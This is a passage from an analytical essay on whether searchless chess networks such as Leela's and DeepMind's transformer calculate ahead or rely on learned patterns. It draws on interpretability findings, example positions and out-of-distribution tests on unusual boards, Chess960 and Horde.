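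Lin and colleagues found components of BT4 that respond to arrangements of this kind. They decomposed the network's activity into many *features*, wrote rules for what some of them seemed to detect, and checked the rules against game positions. One feature, in the fourth of the 15 layers, marks a rook or queen that its owner is about to lose to a skewer. The rule was correct in 71.5% of the cases where the feature was active. Another feature marks squares where the enemy queen threatens mate, and its rule was correct in 67.0% of such cases. This feature is in the second layer, so the network can have done little step-by-step calculation before detecting the threat.

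Each of these two features was active in only 10% to 12% of the cases that fit its rule. The researchers attribute this to the features being more specific than the rules that describe them. We would expect this if the network divides each tactic among many narrow patterns, but the researchers didn't identify the features that cover the remaining cases.

Recognising a tactic by pattern takes more data than calculating it. In Jenner and colleagues' example, White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4. A program that plays the moves forward needs only the rules of chess and a test for checkmate. If someone adds a black bishop that can capture on h4, the program finds the capture and rejects the sacrifice. A pattern has to specify that Black can't capture the rook, that the rook's path is clear, that Black can't block the check and that the king has no escape square. The network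 must learn each condition from examples where the tactic fails because that condition isn't met.

Ruoss and colleagues' experiments with smaller datasets suggest that searchless models need a lot of data. With 10,000 games, or about 15 million labelled moves, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, learning the training examples at the expense of new ones. Puzzle accuracy kept rising as the dataset grew to 100,000 games and then to a million. This is consistent with the models slowly accumulating patterns, but it is weak evidence against a search algorithm. A network that searched internally would still have to learn how to evaluate the positions it reached, and it might need many examples to learn a search procedure at all.

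Patterns should also transfer to unusual positions less well than an algorithm would, but the difference is smaller if the patterns consist of reusable parts. A network that has learned how rooks move and which squares a king can reach may combine these parts correctly on a board unlike any in its training data.

### A fortress, a trapped rook and a king walk

Monroe and Chalmers describe three positions in which CF-240M appears to see far ahead. They chose these positions as illustrations and don't report how often the model fails in similar ones.

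The first is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break through despite a large advantage. It arose in a computer match between Leela and Stockfish. Only moving the king to g7 holds the draw, and CF-240M's policy gives that move 92.8%. The value output predicts a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of a loss. After searching 11 billion nodes, Stockfish scored the position as a seven-pawn advantage for the stronger side, and its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves.

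Fortresses are difficult for search because no line ends in a clear draw until the fifty-move rule applies. The stronger side keeps its material advantage in line after line, so the evaluation at the end of each one still indicates a win. CF-240M can't have calculated far enough to prove the draw, so its move almost certainly came from a static evaluation based on learned knowledge of such structures.

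The fortress also shows why training labels matter. DeepMind's formula would convert Stockfish's score into a winning chance of about 93% for the stronger side. If Stockfish gave similar scores during labelling, a network that imitated them perfectly would misjudge the fortress too. CF-240M's value output was trained on the results of games, some of which would have ended as draws in positions like this.

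In the second position, White's rook is on b3 with a white pawn behind it on b2. Black can trap the rook by advancing a pawn to b4. CF-240M ranks this move first, with a probability of 37%, and predicts a 40.3% chance of a Black win and a 54.1% chance of a draw. During the game, Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation didn't turn in Black's favour until several moves later.

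Monroe and Chalmers then removed the pawn on b2, which gives the rook a way out. The probability of the trapping move fell to 4.76%, and a rook move became the network's first choice. Black's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, fell from about 67% to 56%, even though White had one pawn fewer. The network's preference for the move therefore depends on the rook being trapped, and isn't just a general tendency to advance that pawn. A network that calculated would also change its move, so the experiment doesn't distinguish calculation from a well-learned pattern.

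The third example is grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king walk against Jan Timman. With queens and rooks still on the board, Short walked his king to h2, g3, f4 and g5, into Black's half. CF-240M chooses the right move on all four turns. It learned from self-play, so it can't have copied the moves from a record of Short's game.

Monroe and Chalmers say that this understanding "seems to extend to long-term planning". But CF-240M received each position separately, as in a whole-line puzzle, and only needed to rate the next step above the alternatives. They don't report whether CF-240M would still choose the move to h2 if the king could no longer reach g5 safely, so that first step may not have depended on the later ones.

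### Algorithm, patterns or something in between

Virtually every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the strength of Ruoss and colleagues' model. They infer from its success on these new positions that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. They also conclude that we should view large transformers as a way to approximate algorithms in general rather than as "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns.

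"Approximating an algorithm" can mean giving roughly the same outputs as Stockfish or reaching them through similar steps. Ruoss and colleagues' results show that a network can give roughly the same outputs, with some remaining gap in accuracy. They don't establish that it uses similar steps, because a network could produce similar outputs by combining many patterns.

The critic who tested Leela on composed problems prefers to explain both the network's success on puzzles and its internal signs of lookahead by multi-move patterns, because a pattern may include the squares that pieces will need to reach later. Small networks sometimes discard much of their stored knowledge when they learn a simple rule for a toy task, but the critic doubts that this happens in Leela.

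Erik Jenner doubts that there is a sharp boundary between reasoning and pattern recognition, so he avoids asking which of them Leela's network as a whole does. He and his colleagues claim only that information about particular later moves affects some of Leela's choices.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Jenner's narrower claim is compatible with the critic's account if a multi-move pattern can carry information about later moves. The empirical disagreement is about how well the network generalizes. The more easily a network handles arrangements of pieces that were rare or absent in training, the less likely it is to rely on a separate pattern for each tactic.

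### New positions and unfamiliar ones

A position that a network has never seen can still resemble positions it was trained on. In DeepMind's main test set, 14.7% of the positions, mostly from openings, also occur in the training data. The rest are new, but they come from the same website and the same kinds of players, and they have similar pawn structures and attacks. A network that does well on them can't just be looking up whole boards, but it could still be relying on a large collection of patterns that each cover part of a board.

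*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions: well-known openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with randomly placed pieces. The second set is new but keeps some of the structure of ordinary chess, while the third keeps very little. General-purpose language models did worse on the second set than on the first, and worse still on the third. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings, suggested illegal moves in at most 2.2% of the openings but more than half of the random boards.

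Language models are a poor guide to specialised chess networks, but the study also tested Leela with two seconds of search per move. Leela's average loss per move ranged from 3.91 centipawns on its best set to 53.73 on its worst. Even a program that searches can do much worse on some of these sets, perhaps because the positions are sharper and mistakes in them are more serious. A searchless model's decline on strange boards could therefore show that it relies on patterns only if it were larger than a searching program's decline.

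### A searchless model on strange boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the most direct test of a searchless model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. From DeepMind's dataset, they removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds of position require a pawn promotion, and together they made up less than 0.5% of the data. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the remaining positions to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves. They then tested it on the kinds of position they had removed and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

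| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with ordinary material | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | — |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | — |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | — |
| Many white knights and rooks, placed at random | 90.2% | 2.0% | — |

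The model did almost as well on puzzles with unfamiliar material as on ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the gap of 4.1 points in whole-line accuracy is about the size of its margin of error. The unfamiliar puzzles were slightly shorter, averaging 3.4 plies against 3.7, which may have hidden part of a real difference.

This result is evidence against the idea that the model needs to have seen a tactic with exactly the same material on the board, but it doesn't rule out reliance on smaller patterns. A tactic often involves only a few pieces, so a second queen elsewhere may not affect it. The paper describes the result as compositional generalisation, meaning that the model can combine familiar elements in new ways. Either an internal search or a set of reusable patterns could do that.

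On puzzles with unfamiliar material, the model made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces (pieces that can't move without exposing their own king). In one, it moved Black's queen to g2, which would have been checkmate if the queen hadn't been shielding Black's king from White's queen. We would expect this sort of mistake from a mating pattern that leaves out a condition. But 342 positions had a pinned piece, so the model nearly always took the pin into account.

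Agreement with Stockfish was much lower, at about 30%, in game positions with unfamiliar material. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this, since the model matched Stockfish on 67.7% of puzzles with the same kinds of unusual material. The margin condition suggests a better explanation, which is that a move in these game positions can differ from Stockfish's without being a mistake. A puzzle has one clearly best move, but a player who has just promoted a pawn to a second queen can often win with almost any sensible move.

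The same problem affects the test with many knights and rooks. White has two to four rooks and three to 15 knights against a lone king, and the model matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. The researchers conclude that it couldn't adapt to boards so different from its training data. But nearly every legal move probably wins, and DeepMind's labels treat all forced mates as equal, so the model never learned to prefer the one Stockfish chooses. Counting how often the model stalemates the lone king would be a better test, because even a very shallow search would avoid that. The model also made illegal moves on nearly 10% of these boards, which is easier to interpret because it shows that the model's knowledge of the rules was no longer reliable.

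### Chess variants

Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play complete games of Chess960, which has the same rules of movement but shuffles the starting back rank. Its opponents were five versions of Stockfish, weakened by adding noise to their searches. The model finished third of six in standard chess, between levels 2 and 3, but fifth in Chess960, below level 1. Its rating relative to each opponent fell by 224 to 253 points.

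The weakened engines used the same search in both games, so they serve as a control that the tests on single positions lack. The result is good evidence that the model's strength depends partly on familiar set-ups, but it doesn't show whether the model missed more tactics or misjudged quiet positions with unusual piece placement.

On Lichess, the model had similar ratings in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they lose a similar amount of strength when the pieces start on unusual squares. But the two ratings come from different groups of players, so they are less reliable evidence than the tournament.

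Horde is a much larger change. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model finished last against versions of Stockfish adapted for the game. It won 31 of 250 games as White and, according to the table of results, 45 of 250 as Black (the text says 76, which appears to be the total for both colours). Some success as Black is unsurprising, since capturing undefended pieces is useful in standard chess too. The losses are weak evidence about lookahead, because even a model that calculated accurately would judge the resulting positions by the wrong goal.

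This model is much weaker than the leading searchless networks. It solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, whereas DeepMind's action-value model of the same size solved 95.4% of a different set. A stronger network might transfer better because it has learned more general procedures, or worse because it has learned more specialised patterns. Mészáros and colleagues also didn't sort their puzzles by length, so their 54.7% combines short tactics, which a small pattern could cover, with longer ones that would better test calculation on unfamiliar boards.
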